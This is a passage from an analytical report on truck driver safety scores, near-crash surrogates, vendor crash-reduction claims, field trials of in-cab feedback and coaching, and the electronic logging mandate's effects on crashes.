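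Knipling and af Wåhlberg, in *The Heterogeneity Principle*, trace the case for using such events to H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer. Heinrich wrote in 1941 that accidents without injury mostly had the same causes as those with major injuries. If that were true of driving, researchers could learn about deaths by studying near misses. Knipling compared 915 events involving trucks with a national sample of truck crashes that killed or injured someone:

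| | Recorded events | Fatal and injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver took no avoiding action | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Truck driver was at fault | 80.9% | 55.3% |
| Truck driver was asleep | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The first and last rows are especially important for safety scores. A system records a hard brake because the driver reacted, and a sleeping driver doesn't react. Knipling cites another study, of 3,270 truck events, in which the risk of an event was 1.9 times as high when drivers seemed less tired. A fleet that used event counts to find exhausted drivers could identify the wrong people.

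Knipling also objects to adding different kinds of events into one total. One research team added 1,118 lane drifts to 1,075 other events to capture more cases of fatigue. The team did not base that mix on real crashes, and an earlier study had found that 77.5 percent of lane drifts came from distraction. A fleet manager who sets the weights in a safety score by judgement has the same problem.

In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (2010), Guo, Klauer and colleagues give the main defence of using near-crashes as a substitute for crashes. They used data from the 100-Car study, which had recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, situations in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits. They argued that near-crashes are a good substitute if they have similar causes to crashes and if the frequencies of the two rise and fall together.

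Guo and colleagues found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes, and crashes and near-crashes had about two contributing factors each on average. Both also occurred in almost the same mix of weather, lighting and road surfaces. A driver's expected number of crashes rose by 23 percent with each additional near-crash. When they added near-crashes to the crash data, their estimates of how dangerous various factors were became more precise but consistently lower. A factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is therefore probably at least that dangerous.

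People do most of their driving in good weather, so most crashes and near-crashes will happen in good weather even if their causes differ. Comparing how the events happened is more informative, and the match there was poor. Of the crashes, 54 percent involved a single vehicle, compared with 8 percent of the near-crashes. The 23 percent figure may partly reflect how much each person drove, because the model's only reported predictor is the number of near-crashes.

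Guo and colleagues also found that drivers reacted in 95 percent of near-crashes but only 66 percent of crashes. They don't see this difference as a problem because they consider the reaction part of the outcome rather than a risk factor. Knipling replies that many crashes happen because the driver fails to react. For a safety score, Knipling's view makes more sense, since an employer wants to know which drivers are likely to be asleep or looking elsewhere when the traffic stops.

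The crashes in the 100-Car study were a poor benchmark. The study counted any contact as a crash, and only 12 of the 69 crashes were reported to the police. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, analysed the same data and found a "severe discrepancy" between crashes in which the driver hit the vehicle ahead and near-crashes of the same type. They concluded that these rear-end crashes had little relevance for improving safety.

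Much of the dispute is about what event rates are used for. Knipling accepts that they can predict an individual's crash rate, particularly for minor crashes. A single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could cause both the events and the crashes. Cai and colleagues' later result for injuries suggests that the link isn't limited to minor crashes. Knipling cites Guo and colleagues' figure of 0.21 as a correlation, but it is the regression coefficient behind the 23 percent increase.

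But a measure that predicts who crashes doesn't necessarily explain why people die. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) sorted 2,000 near-crashes by severity and found them useful for studying moderate and severe events, but called for more work on extreme crashes. So a fleet that halves its hard braking shouldn't expect to halve its deaths. Knipling suggests matching specific events to specific crashes, such as hard braking to rear-end collisions in traffic.

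### Samsara's risk model

Samsara's *Compounding Risk report* (September 2026) describes a model that ranks drivers by risk using about 50 inputs, including speeding, phone use, hard braking, miles driven, road type, weather and time on Samsara's platform. The model measures most of them over 60 days of driving. The riskiest tenth of drivers had 47 percent of the crashes, and the riskiest 30 percent had 76 percent. Soderlund (2026) rounds the first figure up to about 50 percent in the headline of *New report*, the company's announcement.

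These figures come from Samsara, which built the model, tested it on its own customers' data, and sells a coaching product that uses the ranking.

The model seems to have ranked the drivers before the crashes happened. Samsara reports that when one driver "later crashed" and another didn't, the model had ranked the first as riskier about three times out of four, compared with half the time by chance. This held for predictions both one day and seven days ahead. However, Samsara trained and evaluated the model on data from the same period, 1 July to 15 December 2025, and doesn't explain how it separated the two sets. If the same drivers were in both, the model could partly have fitted their individual histories and might do worse on new drivers.

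A stronger test would fix the model on a given date, rank drivers whose data wasn't used to build it, and count their crashes over the next six months. Insurance research often has a related weakness because the period covered by the driving data doesn't match the insurance period, so researchers have to assume that people's driving stays the same (*Data Mining of Telematics Data*, 2023).

Part of the ranking also reflects how much people drive. If a tenth of drivers have 47 percent of the crashes, they have 4.7 times the average number per driver, but Samsara lists their crash likelihood as 3.1 times the average and doesn't explain the gap. The lower figure may be a rate per mile or per day of driving, in which case the riskiest tenth would do about 15 percent of the driving and the riskiest 30 percent would do about 36 percent. Ranking drivers by miles alone would probably find some of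 the same people, and Samsara doesn't report how much better its model does.

Samsara's main claim is that risky behaviours compound. For single behaviours, drivers who braked hard were 1.8 times as likely to crash as those who didn't. The ratio was 1.7 for phone use, 1.5 for speeding and 1.2 for close following. Close following also had the weakest effect per event in Cai and colleagues' study, yet Motive's default weights give it 9 points and hard braking only 4. Samsara's ratios may partly reflect mileage, because someone who drives more has more chances both to brake hard and to crash.

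For combinations of behaviours, Samsara instead reports how likely drivers are to be in its model's highest risk tier. Drivers with phone use, distraction and hard braking were 5.4 times as likely as average to be in that tier. The model uses those three behaviours to assign the tiers, so this figure mostly describes how the model works and doesn't mean that these drivers crash 5.4 times as often. The effects also don't multiply, since phone use and distraction each had a ratio of 2.7, which would give 7.3 even before adding hard braking.

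Samsara also reports that the patterns are visible weeks before a crash. It calculated this only for drivers whom the model rated high or very high risk on the day they crashed. The result shows that high ratings tend to last, but it leaves out all crashes by lower-rated drivers.

Samsara uses statistical methods that adjust for other measured factors to argue that aggressive driving, distraction and speeding cause crashes. These methods can miss causes that nobody measured, such as an impossible schedule. It takes field experiments to test whether coaching drivers on these behaviours prevents crashes.

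### From a ranked group to one driver

Suppose Samsara's percentages hold over a year for a fleet of 1,000 drivers, 50 of whom crash once each. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Samsara describes testing it over a day and a week, and drivers can change routes and habits over a year.

| Drivers by predicted risk | Number | Crash | Don't crash | Share who crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
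| Riskiest tenth | 100 | 24 | 76 | 24% |
| Next fifth | 200 | 14 | 186 | 7% |
| Everyone else | 700 | 12 | 688 | 2% |

The ranking is useful for a fleet with time to coach 100 drivers. Coaching the 100 riskiest would reach 24 who are going to crash, compared with about 5 if the fleet chose 100 at random. If coaching prevented a quarter of those crashes, the fleet would avoid 6 crashes instead of about 1. The other 76 drivers would spend some time on coaching they may not have needed.

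The ranking is much less useful for judging one person. A driver in the riskiest tenth has almost five times the average risk, so listing that driver isn't a mistake even if no crash follows. But three-quarters of the 100 drivers in that group would not crash. In a single week, the group would have about half a crash on average, and more than 99 percent of its drivers would have none. More than half of the fleet's crashes would involve drivers outside the group, including 12 among the 700 the model ranked safest.

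If the company instead dismissed the riskiest 100, it would lose 76 people who weren't going to crash that year. An average group of 100 replacements would have about 5 crashes instead of 24 if the risk came entirely from how the dismissed people drove, but about 24 if it came from long hours on bad roads, because the replacements would take over the same runs. Samsara's model ranks people using both driving behaviour and driving conditions, so a driver's rank doesn't show which of the two the risk came from.

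## Field experiments: what scoring and coaching change

To find out whether feedback on their events makes drivers safer, researchers have to switch the feedback on and see what changes. They did this in at least four US trials with working drivers between 2007 and 2016:

| Trial | Who took part | Compared with | Time with feedback | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two carriers | 77 truck drivers | The same drivers before | 13 weeks | FMCSA |
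| Lights and coaching | 315 vehicles at 20 sites | Control sites | Two periods in a two-year study | NIOSH and the CDC Foundation |
| FAST DASH | 17 truck drivers at one fleet | The same drivers before | 4 months | FMCSA |
| Seven fleets | 245 truck and coach drivers | The same fleets before | 9 months | FMCSA |

NIOSH, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, is the US government's research body for workplace safety. Most of these trials tested older equipment, mainly event recorders. An AI dash cam that warns drivers within seconds after they pick up a phone could have a different effect.

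### Two carriers, before and after

FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) describes a Virginia Tech trial at two carriers of a recorder made by DriveCam (now Lytx). One carrier hauled dry goods over long distances, and the other delivered drinks and paper goods locally. The recorder saved 12 seconds of video when it measured a force of about 0.5 g, and the vendor's staff reviewed the clips. Drivers got no feedback for the first four weeks. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed whenever the recorder saved a clip, and managers coached drivers on the more serious events.

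In *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations*, Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi report that recorded events per 10,000 miles fell by 38.1 percent at the long-haul carrier and 52.2 percent at the local one. The study had no control group, so a change in season, traffic or routes could explain part of either fall. The researchers call both effects small and seem to have tested only for a fall. Neither result would reach the usual 5 percent threshold in a test that also allowed for a rise.

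The recorders captured three collisions in the four weeks before feedback and four in the 13 weeks with it, a fall of about two-thirds per mile. But if feedback made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

### Warning lights against coaching

Both carriers introduced the light and the coaching together, so their results can't show which one mattered. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) tested warning lights with and without coaching in pick-up trucks serving oil and gas sites and refrigerated trucks delivering to convenience stores. One group of sites got lights first and coaching later, another got lights and coaching first and then lights alone, and a control group got neither. The researchers randomly assigned the oil and gas company's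 sites, but not the delivery company's.

The light stayed green during normal driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. In the coaching periods, supervisors also reviewed clips with drivers in private. They logged at least one session with 88 percent of the drivers who had a serious clip. All sites, including the controls, got a weekly graph of their overall performance, so the study measures what lights and coaching add to group feedback.

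The vendor picked one clip at random per vehicle per day, and its reviewers scored how risky the driving looked. The main outcome was the share of clips with either serious risky behaviour, such as texting, or several lesser problems at once. At the sites with feedback, that share fell from 10.5 percent to 7.5 percent with lights alone and to 6.0 percent with lights and coaching. At the control sites, it fell from 12.6 to 9.8 percent.

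Bell and colleagues report that with lights plus coaching, the odds of a clip showing serious risky behaviour fell 48 percent further than at the control sites (odds ratio 0.52). The odds ratio for lights without coaching was 0.86 (95 percent range 0.51 to 1.43), so the study doesn't establish that the lights alone had any effect.

The paper's own counts point to smaller effects. At the sites with feedback, 628 clips showed serious risky behaviour before the feedback and 5,353 didn't, so the odds were 0.117. With coaching they were 0.064, or 0.544 times as high. The control sites' odds fell to 0.757 times their earlier level. Dividing 0.544 by 0.757 gives 0.72, a reduction of 28 percent instead of 48. The same calculation gives smaller effects for the other comparisons too:

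| Comparison | Published odds ratio | Ratio from the counts | Square of that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights plus coaching against controls | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Lights alone against controls | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Lights plus coaching against lights alone | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| After feedback stopped, against controls | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

All four published ratios are close to the squares of the ratios calculated from the counts. This would happen if the calculation added the changes across two groups or periods instead of averaging them. The paper doesn't describe that step, so this is an inference. If it is right, coaching still has a statistically significant effect, but a much smaller one than the published ratio suggests.

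The comparison is also a weak test of in-cab warnings in general. The lights reacted to harsh manoeuvres, while many of the serious clips showed phones, missing seat belts or rolling stops. A driver who sees a red flash after braking hard while texting may conclude that the braking was the problem. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that lights might do better if judged only on vehicle manoeuvres. An AI dash cam that names the behaviour gives the driver more information to act on.

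Coaching had a clearer effect on seat belt use, though the published ratio of 0.18 again seems to overstate it. Drivers were unbelted in 21 percent of clips before feedback and 14 percent with coaching. At the control sites, the share rose from 31 to 40 percent, which accounts for more than half of the increase in the gap between the two groups.

### The FAST DASH trial

In the DriveCam trial and Bell and colleagues' study, the evidence of success came from the vendor's own recorder. FAST DASH, a Virginia Tech trial for FMCSA, is more informative because the researchers installed separate equipment to check the results. FMCSA's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing Utilizing a Data Acquisition* (2016) describes the product tested, the waySmart 820, which had no camera. The device tracked speeding, seat belt use and harsh manoeuvres, and gave managers a score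 for each driver. The researchers' equipment, with four cameras, radar and motion sensors, recorded every trip before and during the feedback.

When a driver went at least 5 mph over the limit, or drove faster than 5 mph without a seat belt, a voice in the cab told them to slow down or buckle up. It repeated the message about every 10 seconds. If the driver hadn't corrected the problem after 15 seconds, the system logged a violation that managers could see.

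Seventeen drivers at a North Carolina fleet supplied usable data covering about 1.2 million miles. For the first two months, the system's voice was off and managers saw none of its data. For the next four, the voice was on, managers received weekly reports, and the vendor urged them to coach drivers regularly.

| Average rate | Before feedback | First two weeks | Whole feedback period |
|---|---|---|---|
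| Speeding violations per 1,000 miles | 29.0 | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| Seat-belt violations per 1,000 miles | 11.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Safety-critical events per 10,000 miles | 2.7 | not reported | 2.6 |

The trial's best-known results, a 37 percent fall in speeding violations and a 56 percent fall in seat-belt violations, cover only the first two weeks. Over the whole feedback period, speeding violations fell by about 50 percent and seat-belt violations by about 69 percent.

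Speeding was lowest in weeks 7 and 8, at 11.3 violations per 1,000 miles, and then climbed to 22.6 in weeks 17 and 18. FMCSA describes this as a return to near the original level, but only seven drivers had data for those two weeks, and they had averaged 31.3 before the feedback began. Their rate was still 28 percent lower than that, although a difference that size among seven people could be due to chance. In weeks 19 and 20, the eight drivers with data were 35 percent below their own starting average. One of the eight had no speeding violations in those weeks, while another had 61 per 1,000 miles, up from 35 before the trial.

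FMCSA blames the rise on managers having largely stopped coaching by then. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't record how often anyone coached, and the seat-belt results stayed good under the same managers. The difference is more likely because fastening a belt takes a second and stops the alerts for the rest of the trip, while keeping to the speed limit makes every trip longer. The speeding alerts were also less accurate. When the researchers checked 689 speeding violations against video and road signs, 14 percent were wrong, whereas all 358 seat-belt violations they checked were right.

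### Why safety-critical events did not fall

In this trial, safety-critical events were crashes, near-crashes, lesser conflicts, kerb strikes and unintended lane departures. The researchers searched the sensor data with low thresholds, such as braking at 0.2 g, then watched the video to discard harmless cases. They found 153 events before the feedback and 158 during it, when the drivers covered slightly more miles.

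The simplest explanation is that 17 drivers had too few events to reveal a change. When kerb strikes and events that weren't the driver's fault are excluded, the average rate fell from 1.4 to 1.1 per 10,000 miles, and 11 of the 17 drivers improved. FMCSA reports that this fall was not statistically significant. Its published averages and test result imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of just over half to a rise of about a tenth. Given how much drivers varied, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of about 40 percent, and was more likely to miss a smaller one. It therefore can't rule out a benefit large enough to matter to a fleet.

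The counts by type are less encouraging:

| Type of event | Before feedback (571,000 miles) | With feedback (625,000 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 3 | 4 |
| Near-crash | 24 | 20 |
| Lesser conflict | 39 | 55 |
| Unintended lane departure | 55 | 30 |
| Avoidable kerb strike | 11 | 29 |
| Unavoidable kerb strike | 21 | 20 |

Lane departures nearly halved, but crashes, near-crashes and lesser conflicts together rose from 66 to 79, or about 9 percent more per mile. Chance alone could produce a rise like this even if the feedback had actually reduced these conflicts by about 20 percent, and differences between drivers make the figure even less certain. But if the feedback had halved these conflicts, as it halved speeding violations, the researchers would very probably have seen some sign of a drop.

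The mismatch between what the system scored and what the researchers counted probably contributed to this result. Seat belts protect people in a crash but don't prevent near-crashes, so better belt use couldn't have lowered the event rate. Most of the belt violations also weren't very dangerous. About 85 percent of those the researchers checked happened in parking lots, and 93 percent happened at under 15 mph. Drivers complained that the system nagged them while they moved trucks around the yard.

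The harsh manoeuvres the system recorded bore little relation to the safety-critical events the researchers identified. The system logged only 30 harsh manoeuvres in the entire trial, while the researchers found 311 safety-critical events. The driver with the most hard-turn flags had seven, all for left turns at junctions. Another driver received four hard-brake flags, including one for avoiding a collision and one for a traffic light that had just turned red.

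That leaves less speeding as the main change in scored behaviour that could have reduced conflicts. A slower truck needs less room to stop, so some benefit is likely. Part of the benefit may be less severe crashes, but the trial had only seven crashes, too few to measure this.

The trial's length matters mainly because it limits the number of events recorded. Drivers cut their speeding within two weeks, so they didn't need more time to respond. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in at-fault events, researchers would need about 4 million miles of driving, split evenly between the two periods. That is more than three times the miles driven in the trial, and it assumes that luck is the only source of variation. Running the same trial for longer might not have been enough, because speeding was already slowly rising again.

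The small number of events is therefore the best explanation for the lack of a significant result, but it doesn't explain why conflicts rose or why they overlapped so little with the scored behaviours. A fleet manager reading only the system's reports would have seen speeding violations halve and seat-belt violations fall by two-thirds, and could easily have assumed that conflicts had fallen too.

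### After the feedback stops

Virginia Tech ran FMCSA's largest trial, which covered seven fleets with 225 trucks and motorcoaches, according to FMCSA's *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Data to Assess Distraction and Drowsiness in Drivers* (2021). Drivers spent one month without feedback, nine months with it and the last two months without it. *Performance Assessment of an Onboard Monitoring System for CMV Drivers* (FMCSA, 2016) describes the feedback as flashing lights in the cab and coaching by safety managers.

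Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports results that Susan Soccolich, a Virginia Tech researcher, presented for two of the seven fleets. At one, the rate of high-severity events fell 64 percent during the feedback and was down 73 percent in the two months afterwards. At the other, the reductions were 37 and 69 percent. Soccolich also reported that coaching worked better when it came within a week of the event and less well when it was sporadic.

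Two fleets can't represent all seven, and without a control group it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to the feedback. Event rates were lower after the feedback ended than during it. Drivers may have formed lasting habits, but something else, such as the season or the type of work, may also have lowered the rates.

The magazine says the researchers withdrew the system, but they must have kept recording in order to count events. Overdrive's *FMCSA plans driver EOBR study* describes the final phase as a period with no feedback, so drivers probably still had a recorder in the cab and may have suspected that someone was watching. The researchers may also have had some stake in the results. Heavy Duty Trucking reported beforehand that the trial would use a product from Transecurity, a commercial spin-off from the Virginia Tech institute.

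Bell and colleagues' study is better evidence that the effects last, because it kept its control sites to the end. After the lights and coaching stopped, serious risky behaviour appeared in 4.8 percent of clips from the sites that had received them and 10.6 percent of clips from the control sites. NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems* lists this follow-up as about three months long. The study can't show whether the improvement would last a year or continue under a new supervisor.

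For seat belts, the advantage over the control sites was no longer statistically significant because the control sites had improved, from 40 to 25 percent of clips showing unbelted drivers. The paper doesn't explain why. Coached drivers were unbelted in 15 percent of clips, almost the same as during coaching. In FAST DASH, belt use also held up, even as speeding returned. Drivers seem to keep up a habit that takes little effort more easily than one that slows them down.

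### Safer driving or fewer recorded events

Recorded events can fall because people drive more safely or because they have learned what triggers the recorder. The vendor in Bell and colleagues' study had come to expect this, and changed the trigger settings as customers' drivers learned to "drive softer", so that clips kept arriving.

Suppose a driver is on the phone a fifth of the time, and a recorder saves 40 clips a month after sudden movements. About eight of them will show the phone. If the driver learns to brake more gently and sets off only 20 clips, about four will show it. The manager's report now shows half as many phone events, although the driver uses the phone as much as before. Making the trigger more sensitive would bring those clips back, but the manager could no longer compare this month's hard brakes with last month's.

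Bell and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having the vendor collect extra clips at a fixed, sensitive setting and measuring the share that showed risky behaviour. In the example, that share stays at one in five, so the driver gets no credit for hiding the phone use. But the method can also miss real improvement, such as when a driver halves their hard braking by leaving more space. The main outcome also excluded collisions, because the vendor wouldn't score their severity for fear of legal liability.

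Missing video could also distort the results. Bell and colleagues discarded 16 percent of clips because the camera was blocked or out of position. They don't report whether this happened more often at the sites with feedback. If drivers there were more likely to cover the lens, the remaining clips would make the feedback look more effective than it was.

Hickman and colleagues' results are less protected against drivers learning to avoid triggering the recorder. Their main outcome was the number of valid events the recorder captured per mile, which could have fallen because drivers left more space, stopped braking for amber lights, or both. They argue that being watched can't explain the change because drivers knew about the recorder in both periods. But drivers saw a flashing light only in the second period, which gave them a new way to learn how much force triggered a recording.

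A seat-belt sensor can give a false result. Bell and colleagues mention a study by Levick and Swanson of ambulance drivers, some of whom may have fastened the belt behind their backs. The FAST DASH researchers checked video of 449 moments when the system had logged no violation. The driver was wearing the belt in all of them, though the shoulder strap was loose in 33. This check makes the improvement in belt use one of the most trustworthy results in these trials.

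A better trial would assign depots to feedback or no feedback at random and judge the results with a separate recorder whose data never reach the drivers or their managers. Drivers could then raise their score without affecting the evidence. Even this trial would mostly measure conflicts, because detecting a change in crashes takes far more driving. The FAST DASH researchers recorded seven crashes, counting any contact that transferred measurable energy except kerb strikes. At that rate, a trial would need about 48 million miles without feedback and another 48 million with it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in crashes. A fleet of 500 long-haul trucks would take about nine months to drive each 48 million miles.

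## Deployed systems: crash records before and after monitoring

US trucks together drive 48 million miles in under two hours, so national records can show changes in crashes that the trials were far too small to detect. But outside a trial, nobody assigns monitoring at random, which makes it harder to establish what caused a change.

### The electronic logging mandate

US truck drivers may generally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Many used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017, the government began requiring nearly all of them to use an electronic logging device, which automatically records when the truck is moving. Strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018.

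The logger mandate is automated rule enforcement, not an AI safety score. A logger measures how long someone drives but not how well. The mandate is still relevant to scoring because it made one kind of violation much harder to hide without adding any check on the others.

The Department of Transportation forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied its actual effects in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, using data from about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and the start of September 2018. Their control group was eight of the largest carriers (trucking companies), which had installed loggers years earlier, so a change among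 small carriers but not these eight would probably be due to the mandate.

Compliance with the hours rules improved quickly. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6 percent of inspections of owner-operators, drivers who run their own one-truck business. That rate fell to 8.0 percent under light enforcement and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. Large carriers had few such violations to begin with, and their rate barely changed.

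Unsafe driving and crashes moved the other way. The table compares weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2018 with the same months of 2017:

| Size of carrier | Unsafe-driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One truck | Up 43.4% (from 248 to 356 a week) | Up 11.6% |
| 2 to 6 trucks | Up 18.6% | Roughly the same pattern |
| Large carriers | Up 6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

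The unsafe-driving violations include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. The raw counts probably overstate the mandate's effect. According to Walton College's summary of the published article, unsafe-driving violations at one-truck carriers rose 26 percent, while hours violations fell 43 percent.

Scott and colleagues conclude that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers' and may have increased. The University of Arkansas press release, headlined *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, goes further. In it, Balthrop says that more unsafe driving "likely caused" an increase in accidents.

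The researchers counted crashes but didn't have each carrier's mileage, which is one reason for caution. If owner-operators drove 11.6 percent more miles in 2018, their crashes could have risen by 11.6 percent without any of them driving less safely. The researchers adjusted for total freight shipments and the number of registered carriers, but neither measures how far small carriers drove.

The forecast benefit was also small. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* reports an average of 1,717 crashes a week before the mandate, or about 89,000 a year. Preventing 1,844 of them would reduce the total by about 2 percent, which ordinary changes in traffic and weather could easily hide. The study is therefore good evidence against a large safety benefit, but weaker evidence that the mandate did harm.

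### Making up time on the road

Scott and colleagues explain their results by "offense displacement", a criminology term for switching to another offence when one gets harder to commit. Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile or the load. Suppose a driver used to drive 12 hours at 60 mph, covering 720 miles, and wrote 11 hours in the logbook. With a logger, the driver has to stop at 660 miles or average more than 65 mph to cover 720. A long wait at a loading dock makes this worse because it counts toward the 14-hour limit. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that the figures suggest drivers are "rushing more to get the loads done in that hard window."

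The pattern across carriers fits this explanation. Unsafe driving rose most among owner-operators, who had broken the hours rules most often and so had the most time to make up. But the records don't show whether the drivers who stopped falsifying their logs also started speeding. A busy year for small carriers could also produce a similar pattern.

Here the unmonitored behaviour seems to have got worse, which goes beyond the theory's first prediction that scored behaviour will improve more than unscored behaviour. A safety score that counted speeding would discourage this response, but would add to the pressure on a driver whose schedule was already too tight.

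### Replies and later data

OOIDA, the trade association for owner-operators, had opposed the mandate and welcomed the findings, but its research foundation pointed out two weaknesses, according to Land Line. States can take months to submit crash and inspection data, and the records don't show which carriers were exempt. The missing reports would mostly be from the final months, after strict enforcement began. If reports were missing equally often for large and small carriers, the true rise in crashes would be larger than the study found. Including exempt carriers would make the mandate's effects look smaller.

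Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not the crash results. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he said speeding violations across the industry fell dramatically from the eight months before April 2018 to the eight months after. But the mandate was already in force for more than three months of his first period, and the two periods cover different seasons. An industry-wide total can also fall while violations by owner-operators rise.

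He suggested that drivers had slowed down because many loggers came with telematics that showed their speed to the office. This could help explain why large and small carriers differed, since an owner-operator has no manager to see the data. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* calls the mandate the "backbone for corporate surveillance", because companies that had to buy loggers to track hours could then add other kinds of monitoring.

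Heller and Sanner replied for the Truckload Carriers Association in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, objecting to press coverage that treated fewer crashes as the mandate's overarching goal. That is a weak defence, because the government itself forecast 1,844 fewer crashes.

Nationally, deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024, according to Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* (2026). The mandate was in force throughout that period, so its introduction can't explain the drop.

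Some carriers also still falsify their hours. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that FMCSA revoked 133 logging devices in November 2026, the most it had ever removed at one time. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026), published the following month, describes a study by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspection authorities. Carriers that inspectors had cited for tampering with loggers had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than other carriers. The tampering may not have caused the extra crashes, because inspectors also took more of these carriers' vehicles off the road for defects, which suggests that companies that cheat on hours neglect safety in other ways too.

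### Samsara's 73 percent

AI dash cam vendors report much larger effects. In October 2025, Samsara announced that crash rates had fallen 73 percent over 30 months at fleets with at least 175 vehicles that used its full system of dual-facing cameras, in-cab alerts and coaching. It also gives the figure as about 75 percent. FreightWaves' *AI safety solutions see 73% reduction in crash rates, Samsara report* says the analysis drew on more than 2,600 fleets during their first 30 months as customers.

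The comparison figure is a 37 percent fall. CCJ's *Adoption of dual-facing dash cams outpacing forward only* presents it as the result for customers who had adopted the AI system, but Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* explains that it covers all Samsara fleets of 175 or more vehicles. These fleets were also Samsara customers, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without monitoring.

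If both groups started with 100 crashes, the comparison group would end with 63 and the full-system fleets with 27, which is 57 percent fewer. That would be the added effect of the full system only if the groups were otherwise alike, and they probably weren't. A company that pays for every feature and gets its drivers to accept an inward-facing camera is likely to care more about safety than one that buys basic tracking. It may also have more managers to coach drivers, and it might have improved faster with any product.

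Companies often make other changes when they install cameras, such as buying newer trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *IIHS* (2020) describes a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which trucks with forward collision warning had 22 percent fewer crashes than trucks with neither that nor automatic braking. If those figures held for a fleet that replaced half its trucks with ones that had the warning, its crashes would fall by about 11 percent even if the cameras had no effect.

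Fleets that drop out can also distort the results. Suppose 100 fleets with 10 crashes a year each install cameras. Sixty fleets cut their crashes to 5, and the other 40 see no change, so the average falls by 30 percent. If 30 of the fleets that saw no change then cancel, the average for the remaining 70 is 5.7 crashes, and the vendor can truthfully report a fall of 43 percent among its current customers.

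Samsara also reports that over 30 months at fleets with more than 500 vehicles, recorded phone use fell 98 percent and harsh events fell 84 percent, but speeding fell only 23 percent. As in the FAST DASH trial, the behaviour that saves drivers time seems to have been the hardest to change. Some of the fall in recorded phone use may come from drivers holding the phone where the camera can't see it.

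### Buying cameras after a bad year

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. It matters here because a run of crashes, or the higher insurance bill that follows, gives a company an obvious reason to buy cameras.

Imagine 1,000 fleets with the same underlying risk, each averaging 10 injury crashes a year. At the national rate, that is a fleet of about 280 trucks driving 100,000 miles each. In any one year, chance alone will bring 15 or more crashes to about 83 of these fleets. Suppose those 83 buy cameras, and the cameras have no effect:

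| | Bad year | Next year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 83 fleets that bought cameras | 16.2 crashes on average | 10 on average | Down 38% |
| All 1,000 fleets | 10 on average | 10 on average | None |

The 83 safety managers would have good reason to think the cameras worked, and every number they gave the vendor would be accurate. Larger fleets have steadier records. If each fleet averaged 100 crashes a year and bought cameras after an equally rare bad year, crashes would fall by about 16 percent.

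Regression to the mean alone is unlikely to explain Samsara's result. It happens as soon as the bad luck ends, so it can't explain an improvement that continues for 30 months. And if Samsara's baseline comes from the first months after installation, much of the regression would have happened before Samsara started counting. Selection, other safety measures and fleets that cancel are harder to rule out.

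Success stories from single companies are weaker evidence. Camden, Medina-Flintsch and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Large-Truck Technology and Engineering to Realize Safety Gains*, found eight case studies on the websites of two camera vendors. In one, Cox Petroleum Transport put cameras in 100 tankers and had 80 percent fewer at-fault crashes in the first year. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers that average three crashes a year each, and its cameras have no effect on crashes. By chance, about 37 of those customers will go from five or more crashes one year to one or none the next, a fall of at least 80 percent, and the vendor can pick its case studies from among them.

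A fleet can guard against some of this by comparing its crash rate with its average rate over several earlier years instead of the rate in the year before it bought the cameras.

### How 52.2 percent of events became 52.2 percent of crashes

One of the most influential estimates of what cameras can prevent is based on recorded events in the Virginia Tech trial of DriveCam recorders. Events per mile fell by 52.2 percent at one carrier, but there were too few collisions to show whether crashes also fell.

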